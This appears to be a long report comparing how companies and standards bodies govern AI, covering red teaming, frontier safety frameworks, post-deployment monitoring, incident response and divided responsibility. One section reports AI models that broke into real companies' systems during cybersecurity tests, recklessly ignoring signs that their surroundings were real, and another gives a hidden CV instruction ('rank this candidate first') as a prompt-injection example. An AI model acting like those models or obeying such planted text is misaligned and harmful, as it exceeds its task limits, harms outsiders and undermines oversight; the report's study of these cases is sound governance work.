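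Built-in checks keep working after testing ends. Google borrows the Japanese manufacturing term *poka-yoke*, or mistake-proofing, for designs that prevent an error or make it obvious at once. In its example, a system gives no prediction if an important input is unexpectedly missing. Limiting the rule to important inputs reduces the number of predictions withheld. If the hospital system had 12 inputs, each missing for 1 per cent of patients at random, a rule that covered all of them would leave about 11 per cent of patients without a prediction (1 − 0.99¹² = 0.114). Staff would need another way to plan beds for those patients. A check for missing inputs won't catch a value that is present but wrong, so developers should also set limits on plausible values.

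### Red teaming

Unit tests check for failures that somebody has already thought of, while red teamers look for new ones, often by acting as malicious users would. Google has people do this without a fixed script and uses automated attacks to test more cases. To test agents, it has built a sandbox, a closed imitation of the websites an agent would use, so that mistakes don't affect the real internet.

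Microsoft changed its image generator MAI-Image-1 after such tests, according to the company's own account. The team first tested the model without safety filters and found that it could produce some harmful images. It then switched on filters for requests and images, attacked the system again, and added more detectors where the filters had performed poorly. In a final check on child safety, the team found that a harmless request for "people jumping on a trampoline" could produce pictures of children, even though the request didn't mention them. The team made the filter stricter and accepted that this would block some innocent images.

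For the next version, MAI-Image-2, staff reviewed more than 2,000 generated images and found a very small number that were potentially harmful, all of them ambiguous. As with samples of training data, even finding no harmful images would be consistent with a failure rate of up to about 0.15 per cent, or 1,500 images a day for a service that makes a million a day. Red teaming can prove that a failure is possible, but it gives little evidence of how often the failure will happen, because its attacks aren't a random sample of what users do.

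Scoring the attacks is also difficult. Microsoft reports that its researchers found "significant validity gaps" in common red-teaming metrics and in tests that use one AI system to judge another. A company could therefore run more tests and still draw the wrong conclusion about safety.

Both companies also work with outside organizations. Google gave the UK AI Security Institute early access to its models and had independent firms, including Apollo Research, assess Gemini 3. Microsoft worked with ten firms on general risks and with eight firms and government institutes on severe risks, such as biological and chemical weapons.

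### What the review counts leave out

Microsoft and Google publish some figures for the volume of this work:

| Company | Activity | Reported number | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Sensitive-use reviews | More than 450 | July 2025 to June 2026 |
| Microsoft | Generative-AI reviews | Nearly 2,500 | July 2025 to June 2026 |
| Microsoft | Red-team operations | More than 100 | 2025 |
| Google | Content red-team exercises | More than 350 | 2025 |

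Microsoft's sensitive-use team has handled over 1,900 submissions since 2019, nearly a quarter of them in the latest year. More than 30 per cent of that year's cases involved agents or similarly autonomous systems. These figures show that the reviews exist and that many teams use them.

None of these totals shows how many releases the reviewers stopped, delayed or changed. Microsoft's total would be 450 whether its reviewers had approved every case without comment or turned down 100. Few refusals wouldn't prove that the reviews were lax, because teams may fix or abandon bad ideas before submitting them. Readers could judge the reviews better if the companies published how many cases passed unchanged, passed with conditions, were withdrawn or failed.

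The units are also unclear. Each company decides what counts as an exercise or operation, so there is no reason to think Google's 350 exercises involved more work than Microsoft's 100 operations. Microsoft describes the 2,500 variously as reviews, releases and cases that teams submitted for guidance. They amount to about ten every working day, so many were probably brief. Microsoft now has employees answer a few factual questions, and software uses the answers to select the applicable requirements. This leaves experts more time for harder cases, if employees answer correctly.

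### Capability thresholds for the strongest models

An impact assessment starts from what a team wants a system to do. A general-purpose model has too many possible uses to list, so developers of the strongest models have also written frontier safety frameworks, which start from what the model can do. In these frameworks, a company names dangerous capabilities and sets out which safeguards it will apply if a model acquires them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* traces the idea to METR's own work in 2023 and counts twelve developers with such a policy. Anthropic published the first in September 2023.

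Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, works roughly as follows:

1. Google defines a critical capability level. For example, a model reaches one if it gives people with modest resources enough help with biological or chemical weapons to add to the expected harm on a severe scale.
2. It tests models with "early warning evaluations" and sets an alert threshold, meant to sound before a model reaches the level.
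3. If a model crosses the alert threshold, experts assess how close it is to the level and plan a response.
4. For a model that reaches the level, Google applies safeguards against misuse and theft, and writes a safety case, a reasoned argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.
5. Google releases the model to outsiders only after an internal body accepts that argument.

The difficult part is telling whether a model has reached a threshold. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in August 2026, after testing its then-unreleased model Astra, the company concluded that it could not rule out "critical" ability in cybersecurity. Treating doubt as a reason to act is a cautious way to apply a threshold. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra, so the finding did not block the model permanently.

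Anthropic had a similar problem in February with a threshold for models that automate AI research. Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but admitted that ruling this out was getting harder and that the assessments were "more subjective than we would like". Who makes the final judgement matters a great deal when a test result is subjective.

### Who may stop a release, and who may change the rule

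Google is the least specific about who approves a release. "The appropriate governance function" must approve an external release, but the framework doesn't identify that function. It may be the launch forum at Google DeepMind. Google reviews the framework at least once a year, and "appropriate corporate governance bodies" review any new version.

Under version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the company's risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body Anthropic set up to help keep the company to its public mission. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that rivals' models pose similar risks, the board and the trust must both approve the decision. The board can change the policy after consulting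 the trust.

Outside experts review some of Anthropic's risk reports, and Anthropic lets them publish their criticism. In April, version 3.2 gave the trust the power to request such reviews and to approve the choice of reviewers. Reviewers still can't stop a release, and their comments may arrive after the decision.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a Safety Advisory Group of company staff recommends safeguards, the company's leaders can accept or reject the advice, and the board can reverse their decision. In May, OpenAI (2026) confirmed that this framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. A critical post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objects that OpenAI doesn't specify how sure it must be that the safeguards work, and concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

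| Company and version | Who may stop a release | Can the company change the rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Google, 3.1 (April 2026) | An unnamed governance function | Yes, with review by corporate bodies |
| Anthropic, 3.0 (February 2026) | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; board and trust in some cases | Yes, by a board decision after consulting the trust |
| OpenAI, 2 (April 2025) | Company leaders, whom the board can overrule | Yes, it is the company's own policy |

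Each company can stop its own releases and rewrite its own release rules. These powers are real, and a named officer who refuses to approve a release may be hard to ignore. But the people who hold these powers, or their colleagues, also answer for the company's commercial success.

The rules change. Anthropic (2026) lists five versions of its policy that took effect between February and July, the latest being the current version, 3.4. Some changes make a rule clearer or stricter, while others relax it. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a set of evaluations three days after a three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months. The company's reason was that rushing makes tests worse, which is plausible, but an outside regulator might have kept the deadline and asked for more staff.

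All three companies also take their rivals into account. When Google judges the remaining risk of a release, it may consider whether other public models are just as capable and have weaker safeguards. AI News' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* reports that OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protection. This has some logic, because a company prevents little harm by protecting its own model if a would-be attacker can already use an unprotected one. But every company can reason this way, so one careless release could lower the standard for all of them.

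### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic promised more in version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) than it does now. That version described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risks acceptable. The commitment didn't depend on what other companies did, and Anthropic dropped it on 24 February 2026 with version 3.0.

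The company's reason was that total risk depends on every developer. If a careful company paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would determine how fast AI advances, and the careful one could no longer do safety research on leading models. Anthropic therefore separated what it plans to do regardless of rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also promised to publish safety goals and a risk report every three to six months. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

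Anthropic still promises to delay in either of two cases. In the first, it has or will soon have a highly capable model, and it has clear evidence that no rival will soon catch up. In the second, it has strong evidence that all rivals with such models can make a strong case that those models are safe. Neither condition holds in a close race with even one careless competitor, which is when a promise to pause would require the greatest sacrifice.

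Critics replied that this defeats the purpose of a promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi reports that many outsiders think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now consider any such pledge from an AI company worthless. He asks why anyone else should make one if Anthropic can't keep its own. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, is more sympathetic. GovAI worries that other companies will weaken their own commitments, but prefers a company that is honest about its limits to one that makes promises it won't keep.

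The disagreement depends partly on what would happen if Anthropic paused. Its argument is strong if less careful companies would simply take the lead, but the old promise was worth more than Anthropic allows if a pause would put pressure on rivals or persuade governments to act. Nobody has tested either prediction, because Anthropic never paused under the old rule. The critics have a stronger argument about trust, because a company that can withdraw a promise when it becomes too burdensome has given outsiders little reason to rely on the next one.

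Version 3.1 states explicitly that Anthropic can still choose to wait, and on 30 November 2026 it did. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that the company postponed its next frontier model to strengthen safeguards against unauthorised hacking, and might extend the delay in January. Its chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that much depends on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold back a model when something looks wrong. Anthropic was willing this time, amid growing criticism from AI safety researchers. Nolan's *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026) reports that the company's shares rose on the news. One day's trading is weak evidence, but it suggests that investors don't always punish a short delay. A pause of many months, with a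 rival's stronger model already on sale, would be a much harder test.

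## Monitoring and repair after deployment

A system that passed every test before launch can still get worse, because its users and surroundings keep changing. The hospital system that predicts how long surgery patients will stay learned from old records. If the hospital begins to treat older patients, or sends people home sooner after a hip replacement, those records become a poorer guide. Monitoring is how the hospital finds out, and it works as a loop:

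1. The team chooses signals to watch, such as the share of predictions that turn out right to within a day.
2. It sets an alarm level for each signal.
3. When a signal crosses its level, someone investigates whether the cause is the data, the model, the surrounding software or chance.
4. The team repairs the fault, or switches the system off until it can.
5. It compares the repaired version with the one in service.
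6. It releases the new version, often to a few users first, and goes back to watching.

Raising the alarm level catches more problems but causes more false alarms. Suppose the system normally predicts 80 per cent of hospital stays to within a day, and the hospital checks 100 patients a week. If the alarm goes off whenever fewer than 72 predictions are right, chance alone will trigger it in about 2 per cent of weeks, or once a year. If accuracy really falls to 70 per cent, it will go off in 62 per cent of weeks. Raising the level to 76 catches the fall in 89 per cent of weeks but causes about seven false alarms a year. Even at the lower level, the alarm has a 95 per cent chance of going off within three weeks of the fall, which is probably soon enough for planning beds but far too slow for a system that sets drug doses.

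Google advises developers to balance quick fixes against lasting ones. If the system starts to overestimate hospital stays after hip replacements, an engineer could subtract two days from those predictions the same afternoon. But someone has to remove the correction after the model is retrained, or the system will adjust the predictions twice.

Retraining can go wrong when the system's predictions have influenced the new records. Staff who plan discharges around the predictions may send some patients home on the predicted day because of the prediction, so the new records make the system look more accurate than it is. NIST's suggested actions for Measure 2.4, which myctrl.tools reproduces, include considering such feedback loops when results in use differ from results in testing.

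Google wants developers to analyse how a new version differs from the old one, and how the change will affect users, before they release it. The hospital could run both versions on the same patients for a month while showing staff only the old version's predictions. Microsoft says its engineers release changes in stages to the agent that answers customers' questions on its websites. They compare versions on real traffic and can pause or reverse a change. They also halt deployment if the agent fails automated tests of safety and of whether its answers match their sources.

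### A drift calculation

The hospital learns within days, when the patient goes home, whether a prediction was right, but a lender may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays. Teams therefore also monitor a system's inputs, and Google recommends testing the inputs' statistics for unexpected changes.

A common measure is the population stability index, which compares the shares of each category in the training data and in live use. For each category, the team calculates

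(live share − training share) × ln(live share ÷ training share)

and adds up the results, where ln is the natural logarithm. A category that grows and one that shrinks both raise the index, because the two factors always have the same sign. Suppose the hospital's patients have become older:

| Age | Training share | Live share | Difference | ln(live ÷ training) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
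| Under 60 | 50% | 30% | −0.20 | −0.511 | 0.102 |
| 60 to 74 | 30% | 30% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 75 and over | 20% | 40% | 0.20 | 0.693 | 0.139 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | | | 0.241 |

The alarm is usually set at 0.25, so it doesn't go off even though the share of the oldest patients has doubled. That threshold is a rule of thumb from credit scoring, and nothing specific to hospitals justifies it.

Whether the lack of an alert matters depends on how accurate the system is for each age group, which the index doesn't measure. The index is 0.24 in both of the following cases. If the system is right for 90 per cent of the youngest group, 80 per cent of the middle group and 60 per cent of the oldest, the change in age mix lowers its overall accuracy from 81 to 75 per cent. If it is right for 60, 80 and 90 per cent, the same change raises its overall accuracy from 72 to 78 per cent.

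The index can even be zero while predictions go wrong. If a new recovery programme sends hip patients home two days earlier, their ages stay the same, but the relationship between their records and their length of stay changes. Engineers call this concept drift, whereas data drift is a change in the inputs. *Deployment and Monitoring of AI systems*, a chapter of training material for developers, covers ways to detect both. To catch concept drift, the hospital has to compare the predictions with patients' actual lengths of stay.

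Small samples cause false alarms. If a ward admits 20 surgery patients a week, and the mix of ages it draws on hasn't changed at all, the index will still reach 0.25 in about 11 per cent of weeks, or roughly six times a year. (This counts weeks when one age group is absent, which makes the index infinite.)

NIST suggests using statistical tests or human expertise to judge such differences. A test allows for sample size, but in a large sample it can flag differences too small to matter. With a million live records, a shift from 50 to 50.2 per cent is statistically significant and almost certainly harmless. The index is still worth calculating because it takes little computation and is available early, as long as the team checks accuracy after an alarm and occasionally without one.

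### What each guideline asks for

Google names several signals to monitor, including user surveys and input statistics, but sets no schedule and doesn't say who should do the monitoring. In its February 2026 progress report, Google describes broader monitoring of its own products. Automated systems and human reviewers check logs, user feedback, social media and reports from trusted partners for misuse and ways to improve the products. The company gives no figures for what they found.

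Version 2 of Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard had one goal on failures and another on ongoing monitoring. Under the first, a team had to identify predictable failures, including false positives and false negatives, document how it would avoid or manage those likely to hurt someone, and plan for unforeseen failures. Under the second, it had to list its monitoring methods, including automatic alerts and ways for customers and the public to report problems. It also had to record which events it would watch, how often it would review them and how it would set priorities. The team chose the review frequency itself, so it could pick monthly reviews for a system that needed daily ones.

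The Standard's 2026 revision adds a chapter on AI applications that Microsoft gets from other companies and deploys itself. Microsoft requires teams to monitor these applications, using methods such as logs and user feedback, and to document an incident response plan. Where appropriate, they pass what they learn back to the original developer. This is useful because the deployer often sees a fault first, but only the developer can repair the model.

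NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) covers both monitoring and repair, as voluntary outcomes. Under Measure 2.4, organisations monitor a system's functionality and behaviour in production. Under Measure 3, they also assign staff and methods to track risks over time, including unexpected risks and those that current techniques can't easily measure. They give users and affected communities ways to report problems and appeal against outcomes, and use the results to evaluate the system. A hospital that followed this advice would treat a patient's complaint about an early discharge as evidence about the model, when it might otherwise have gone only to the complaints office.

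Under Manage 2.4 of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, named people have the responsibility and the means to override or deactivate a system that behaves inconsistently with its intended use. Under Manage 4.2, the organisation builds improvements into system updates. Under Manage 4.3, it tells "relevant AI actors, including affected communities" about incidents and errors. NIST doesn't specify how soon to tell them or how serious an error has to be to report.

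ISO/IEC 42001 has a separate control for event logs, the records of what a system did and when. An organisation must decide at which stages to keep them, and must keep them at least while the system is in use. The accompanying guidance suggests recording the time of each use, the data the system worked on and any output outside the intended range. With such a log, the hospital could reconstruct why it ran out of beds on a particular night. Other controls require the organisation to give outsiders a way to report adverse impacts and to document a plan for telling users about incidents. The organisation writes the plan, so it decides what counts as an incident.

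| Guideline | What to monitor | How often | Who monitors | Whom to tell outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's practices | Performance, user feedback and input statistics | No schedule | Not specified | Nobody specified |
| Microsoft's Standard, version 2 | Events the team lists, including reports from customers and the public | As the team documents | Product team | Customers, in some cases where a use proves unsuitable |
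| AI RMF | Behaviour in production, known and emerging risks, complaints and appeals | "Regularly", at intervals the organisation sets | Staff the organisation assigns | Relevant AI actors, including affected communities |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Operation and performance, with event logs at least during use | Organisation decides | People the organisation assigns | Users, under the organisation's own plan |

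None of the four sets a number for how often to check or how much a signal may change, which leaves room for products with different needs. Their vagueness about telling outsiders is harder to defend, because an organisation has an obvious reason to keep quiet about its own mistakes, and a patient who got the wrong bed because of a model may never learn that a model was involved. Some laws require companies to report serious incidents regardless of their own plans.

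### Chatbots and agents

Suppose a bank gives its customers a chatbot. The bank can easily measure how quickly the chatbot replies, but it can't easily check whether the answers are right, because nobody has a list of correct answers to compare with the day's conversations. Its dashboard may show no problems on a day when every answer about mortgage fees is wrong.

Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, collect problems of this kind for NIST. They draw on 87 papers and three workshops held in 2025, with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. They sort monitoring into six categories:

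- functionality: whether the system still works as intended;
- operations: whether the service stays up;
- human factors: whether people understand the system and get good output;
- security: whether it resists attacks and misuse;
- compliance: whether it follows laws and other rules;
- large-scale impacts: what it does to people and society more widely.

The bank's dashboard covers only operations. Workshop participants said more about human factors than the papers did. The report doesn't measure how common the experts' difficulties are, but their complaints are specific enough to be useful. For example, one participant said it was unclear what to do with the information after a monitor detected an anomaly.

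A bank that has no right answers to check against can ask customers to rate the answers they get, but participants warned that people ignore pop-up surveys unless they are unhappy. Suppose 900 of 1,000 customers are satisfied and 1 per cent of them respond, while 20 per cent of the 100 dissatisfied customers do. The bank receives 9 good ratings and 20 bad ones, so 69 per cent of its ratings are bad although only 10 per cent of its customers are unhappy. It could still use the ratings to detect a trend if response rates stayed steady, but not to detect errors that customers don't notice. A customer may give a good rating to a confident wrong answer about a fee.

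Bank staff could instead check a random sample of conversations. This avoids the bias in the survey, but it is slow, and staff would have to read what customers wrote about their debts or divorces. Having another model review the conversations would cost less, but its judgements need checking too. Rao and colleagues also cite work on the legal obstacles to sharing logs: the logs may contain personal data that a company can't share without consent, and contracts with business customers may forbid sharing them.

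One compromise is to study conversations in bulk. Microsoft analysed 37.5 million Copilot conversations for a report on how people use the product, after removing identifying details and combining the data. A study like this can show that many people ask about their health at night, but to find out whether one of them got dangerous advice, analysts have to look more closely at individual conversations.

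Agents are easier to monitor in one respect, because their actions leave traces that can be checked, such as a hotel booking. But the model, the application and the booking site may all come from different companies, so no single company has the whole record. Rao and colleagues list scattered logs as a barrier to monitoring, along with difficulty seeing what outside applications do with a model's output.

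Agents may also do different things when given the same task twice, which makes errors harder to investigate and repair. If an agent cancels the wrong booking once in 20 attempts on average, an engineer has to run the task 59 times in a test environment to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing the error (0.95⁵⁹ = 0.048). Ten runs without an error after a repair are therefore weak evidence that the repair worked.

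A deployer's product may also change even when its own staff have changed nothing. Participants said it was difficult to keep up with vendors' releases and to check new features before they go live. The bank can protect itself by rerunning its private test questions after every update. It can reverse a bad update only if the vendor still offers the old model.

Logs can themselves be incomplete. Microsoft describes a case in which outside researchers found that an attacker could use Copilot to open files without leaving an entry in the audit log that customers rely on. The audit log could not show whom the flaw might have affected, so Microsoft searched more than 90 million entries from a separate logging system that did record the activity. It found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw or that customers had been harmed, and it repaired the audit log.

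### What Microsoft's incident figures cover

An incident response plan sets out who investigates a failure, who can stop the system and who talks to the people affected. In 2025 Microsoft adopted standard playbooks for AI incidents on 13 topics, so that its security response centre, product teams and lawyers would follow one process. Staff rehearse them in drills. The company doesn't publish the playbooks or list the topics, so outsiders can't judge the playbooks' quality.

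The same centre received over 11,000 submissions in 2025. It investigates security reports in general, and Microsoft doesn't say that all of these concerned AI. More than 600, or about one in 18, became full AI safety or security cases. Microsoft classed 28 per cent of these cases as "not a vulnerability" and 7.4 per cent as "not a safety harm", and staff couldn't reproduce another 4.5 per cent. The largest group of actual problems was information disclosure, at 21.3 per cent, followed by harm derived from AI, at 13 per cent.

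These figures are more informative than Microsoft's counts of reviews before launch because they include outcomes, but they are still a poor measure of product safety. A rise in reports could mean that the products got worse, more researchers were looking, or reporting became easier. Microsoft also doesn't say how long repairs took, which would give customers a better measure of the quality of its response than the number of playbooks.

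### Incidents before deployment

An AI system can also cause harm before deployment. Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic judged that the models had also behaved badly by discounting evidence that their surroundings were real and pursuing their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt to conceal what they had done.

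Meta and Google had the same problem as Anthropic. CNN reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) that Meta had confirmed an incident, and Google later confirmed that Gemini had entered real companies' systems during tests.

Most of the monitoring advice above starts too late for such cases. Google recommends monitoring "after deployment", Measure 2.4 applies to systems in production, and ISO/IEC 42001 calls for logs, at a minimum, while a system is in use. A developer could follow all three without monitoring a model during testing. The old assumption that tests are contained held as long as the model couldn't find a way out of the test environment.

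In October 2026 three US agencies published ten voluntary practices for this situation. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. (The NSA is the National Security Agency, and CISA is the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency.) According to gHale (2026), in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents*, the advice is especially for models that are not yet deployed or have reduced safeguards. The practices fall into five stages:

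- Prepare: limit what agents can reach, and get staff ready to respond.
- Detect: watch for unexpected activity, and check that the monitors work.
- Respond: keep and analyse evidence, and shut down the unwanted activity.
- Recover: confirm that containment holds before letting agents resume.
- Report: work with those affected, notify the government and share information publicly.

These stages extend NIST's general guide to cybersecurity incidents, which was revised in April 2025 and is listed on NIST's *Incident Response* page as SP 800-61r3. The main difference is that the problem comes from an agent's own actions rather than from someone attacking a system. In what the agencies call a control incident, an agent takes significant actions that its operator didn't instruct and that break the limits on its task or undermine human oversight. The harm can also occur outside computing, such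 as when an agent makes a payment without permission.

The definition excludes actions that an attacker caused. If a malicious web page tricks a browser agent into buying something, the agencies treat the agent as having followed instructions, even though the instructions didn't come from its user. The Anthropic cases would probably count, even though the models had instructions to attack something, because real companies were outside the intended scope of the tests. The agencies also define near misses, which create a foreseeable risk of an incident without causing one. A tester who finds the open internet connection before the model uses it has found a near miss, and can learn nearly as much from it as from an incident, with much less harm.

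NIST is still working out how developers, deployers and users should divide responsibility for AI incidents. Its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announces a report, IR 8621, on a May meeting of more than 400 people. The report covers attacks on AI systems as well as harm from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. NIST also plans to update SP 800-61 and help model developers prepare for incidents. Slides from the workshop, NIST's *AI Incident Management*, separate the work on attacks from the work on misuse and malfunction. This separation makes sense for writing guidance, but a team may not know in the first hour which kind of incident it has.

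The October practices go furthest beyond the older guidelines on reporting, because they call for telling the government and the public as well as those affected, though they are still voluntary. NIST, NSA and CISA also advise developers to give outsiders a way to report incidents to them. This could matter a great deal to a company that a model broke into during a test, since the company never chose to use the model and may notice the intrusion before the developer does.

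## Which systems, actors and harms each guideline covers

A recommended practice helps only if the guideline covers the system in question and addresses someone who can carry out the practice. Some guidelines cover a single product, while others cover a whole organisation. Some address only the developer, who builds a system, while others include the deployer, who puts it to use. Publishers wrote most of the older guidelines for predictive models, which score or classify things, rather than for generative models or agents.

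| Document | What it governs | Whom it addresses | Kind of AI | Harms named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's practices | A product and its model | Developers | Mainly predictive | Errors, unfairness, loss of privacy, attacks |
| Microsoft's Standard, version 2 | An AI system | Microsoft's own developers | Mainly predictive, with some rules for generated media | Worse service, unequal allocation, stereotyping, system failures |
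| Microsoft's Standard, 2026 | Models, platform services and applications | Microsoft as developer, and as deployer of other companies' applications | Predictive, generative and agents | Dozens in a separate catalogue, including psychosocial risks |
| AI RMF 1.0 | An organisation and its systems | Anyone who designs, develops, deploys or uses AI | Any | Harm to people, organisations, society and the environment |
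| Generative AI Profile | An organisation and its systems | Same as the AI RMF | Generative | Twelve risks, from false output to help with weapons |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | An organisation | Those that develop, provide or use AI | Any | Impacts on individuals, groups and society |
| IEEE 7000 | The design of a system | Engineers and their managers | Any | No fixed list; the team derives them from people's values |
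| prEN 18286 (draft) | An organisation's quality management | Developers that must comply with the EU AI Act | High-risk systems of any kind | Harm to health, safety and fundamental rights |

The table leaves out frontier safety frameworks, which cover only a company's strongest models and a few catastrophic harms.

An organisation that adopts ISO/IEC 42001 decides which of its activities the management system covers. It could include its customer-service chatbot and leave out the software it uses for hiring, so a buyer needs to read the certificate's scope to know which systems it covers.

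Nine of the 17 goals in version 2 of Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard applied to every AI system. Three more referred teams to the company's privacy, security and accessibility rules, and whether the other five applied depended on what the system did. The goal on allocation, for example, covered systems whose outputs "directly affect" who gets a job, a loan or another important opportunity. A general-purpose language model has no such effect until somebody builds a product on it for a use such as hiring. This limit is partly reasonable, because nobody can compare selection rates before there are applicants. But the strictest fairness test then starts only after the model maker, the company best able to retrain the model, has finished its work.

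The type of AI also affects which dangers a guideline's writers could foresee. An applicant can hide the words "rank this candidate first" in white text on a CV. An older program that counts years of experience would ignore them, but a language model may follow them. NIST's 2023 definition of an AI system is broad enough to include language models and agents, but developers need more than a definition to deal with hidden instructions. Microsoft now teaches its engineers to look for several dangers specific to agents, such as false information planted in an agent's memory and agents that interfere with one another.

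Guidelines that name more harms tend to name them less precisely. A product team can test for unequal selection rates but can hardly test for harm to "the planet", which NIST includes. Microsoft's shorter list in version 2 was easier to check, but it had no goal on energy use or copyright, both of which NIST's Generative AI Profile includes. The guidance in ISO/IEC 42001 suggests considering effects on employment, which would include a recruiter losing their job to the software.

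### A CV-screening tool built on another company's model

Suppose a small firm builds a tool that reads CVs and scores each applicant from 0 to 100. The tool runs on a large AI company's language model, and the firm sells it to employers. The AI company chose the model's training data, the firm wrote the scoring instructions, and each employer decides what score earns an interview.

That last choice can determine whether the tool treats groups equally. In a test with 1,000 applicants from each of two groups, the tool maker gets these results:

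| Cut-off | Group A selected | Group B selected | Ratio of B to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 500 | 450 | 0.9 |
| 80 | 100 | 50 | 0.5 |

With a cut-off of 60, the tool passes the four-fifths rule that US agencies use for hiring. If an employer with too many applicants raised the cut-off to 80, the tool would fail badly, although the tool maker's reported ratio of 0.9 would still be true for a cut-off of 60. Someone therefore has to test the tool at the cut-off the employer uses, and the guidelines differ on who that should be.

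Microsoft's rules bind only Microsoft, which could be the tool maker, the model maker or the employer buying the tool. As the tool maker under version 2, it would have had to compare selection rates between groups and make the system understandable to recruiters and applicants. As the model maker, it mostly had to give other companies information. Microsoft required a Transparency Note, which describes what a platform service can do, where it falls short and which uses nobody has evaluated. If another company designed the screens, Microsoft's team had to give that company guidance on human oversight and how to test it, but the company was free to ignore the guidance. Version 2 had no chapter for Microsoft as an employer buying the tool, though the 2026 edition does.

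Microsoft divides responsibility for its cloud services with the customer. It takes operational responsibility for all of a finished product such as Copilot, but when a customer builds on its Azure platform, the two share responsibility for model design, tuning and integration. Customers are responsible for how their own organisations use AI. In the example, Microsoft's customer is the tool maker, and the tool maker's customer is the employer. Microsoft's division barely covers what the tool maker owes the employer.

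NIST addresses all three companies in the AI RMF but doesn't divide the work between them. The model maker might test for stereotypes, the tool maker might assume that those tests were enough, and the employer might assume that the tool maker had checked everything. Each could say it was using the framework. NIST includes policies for risks from other companies' software and data, so a careful tool maker would ask the model maker what it had tested, but the framework doesn't require the model maker to answer.

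The most useful provision for this case is a control in ISO/IEC 42001 that requires an organisation to allocate responsibilities between itself, its partners, suppliers and customers. A tool maker that conforms to the standard could agree with each employer that the employer will report its cut-off and the tool maker will test it. If the employer also adopts the standard, another control requires it to use AI systems according to the intended uses set out in their documentation. But the tool maker has much less influence over its own supplier, because a model maker with thousands of customers is unlikely to negotiate its testing with one small firm.

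| Document | Model maker | Tool maker | Employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's practices | Advice on data, testing and monitoring | Same advice, though it can't inspect the model's training data | Not addressed |
| Microsoft's Standard, version 2, with Microsoft in each role | Evaluation for stereotyping; information for others | Selection rates, human oversight, review as a sensitive use | No separate rules |
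| Microsoft's Standard, 2026, with Microsoft in each role | Requirements for models | Requirements for applications, with extra ones for some uses | Deployer Chapter, if another company made the tool |
| AI RMF | Addressed, without a division of tasks | Addressed, without a division of tasks | Addressed, without a division of tasks |
| ISO/IEC 42001, if the company adopts it | Its own processes | Its own processes, and responsibilities agreed with others | Its own processes, including use as intended |
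| prEN 18286 | Not for this tool | Quality management | Not addressed; its legal duties come from the AI Act |

Some problems are still nobody's responsibility. A recruiter might paste 200 CVs into a general chatbot instead of using a hiring tool. The model maker didn't design the chatbot for hiring, there is no tool maker, and the recruiter probably doesn't think that typing a question counts as building a system. NIST's definition of "AI actors" includes individuals who operate AI, so its framework technically covers the recruiter, but the recruiter is unlikely to work through the framework's 72 subcategories first.

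Another problem is visible only when results from several employers are compared. Suppose ten employers each have a 20 per cent chance of wrongly rejecting a qualified applicant. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten reject the same person is about one in ten million (0.2¹⁰). If all ten use the same tool with the same cut-off, and the tool misreads that person's CV the same way every time, the chance is 20 per cent. Each employer's error rate is the same in both cases, so none of them would find anything wrong. NIST lists "homogenization" among the risks in its Generative AI Profile, but no document in the table assigns a particular company to look for this pattern. The tool maker is the obvious choice because it may be the only company that sees the results from all ten employers.

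These documents describe applicants as people to protect, consult or inform, but rarely describe anything applicants can do themselves. NIST's outcomes include a way for them to appeal. Applicants can't use it if they don't know that a tool scored their CV, and none of the three companies is clearly responsible for telling them. Some laws assign that duty, usually to the employer.

### Microsoft's redesigned Standard

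Microsoft's own rules had the same problem with products made of several parts. Microsoft wrote the first two versions of its Standard in 2019 and 2022, before chatbots became common. It added requirements for generative AI in 2023, and guidance in 2024 and 2025 on topics such as lasting memory and agents that operate a computer. A team building an agent had to combine all of these.

The 2026 edition starts from the level of the AI stack that Microsoft is building. Models, such as its image generator MAI-Image-2, are at the bottom. Platform services, which customers use to build and run their own AI, are in the middle, and applications such as Copilot are at the top. Agents can appear at any level, so Microsoft didn't give them their own.

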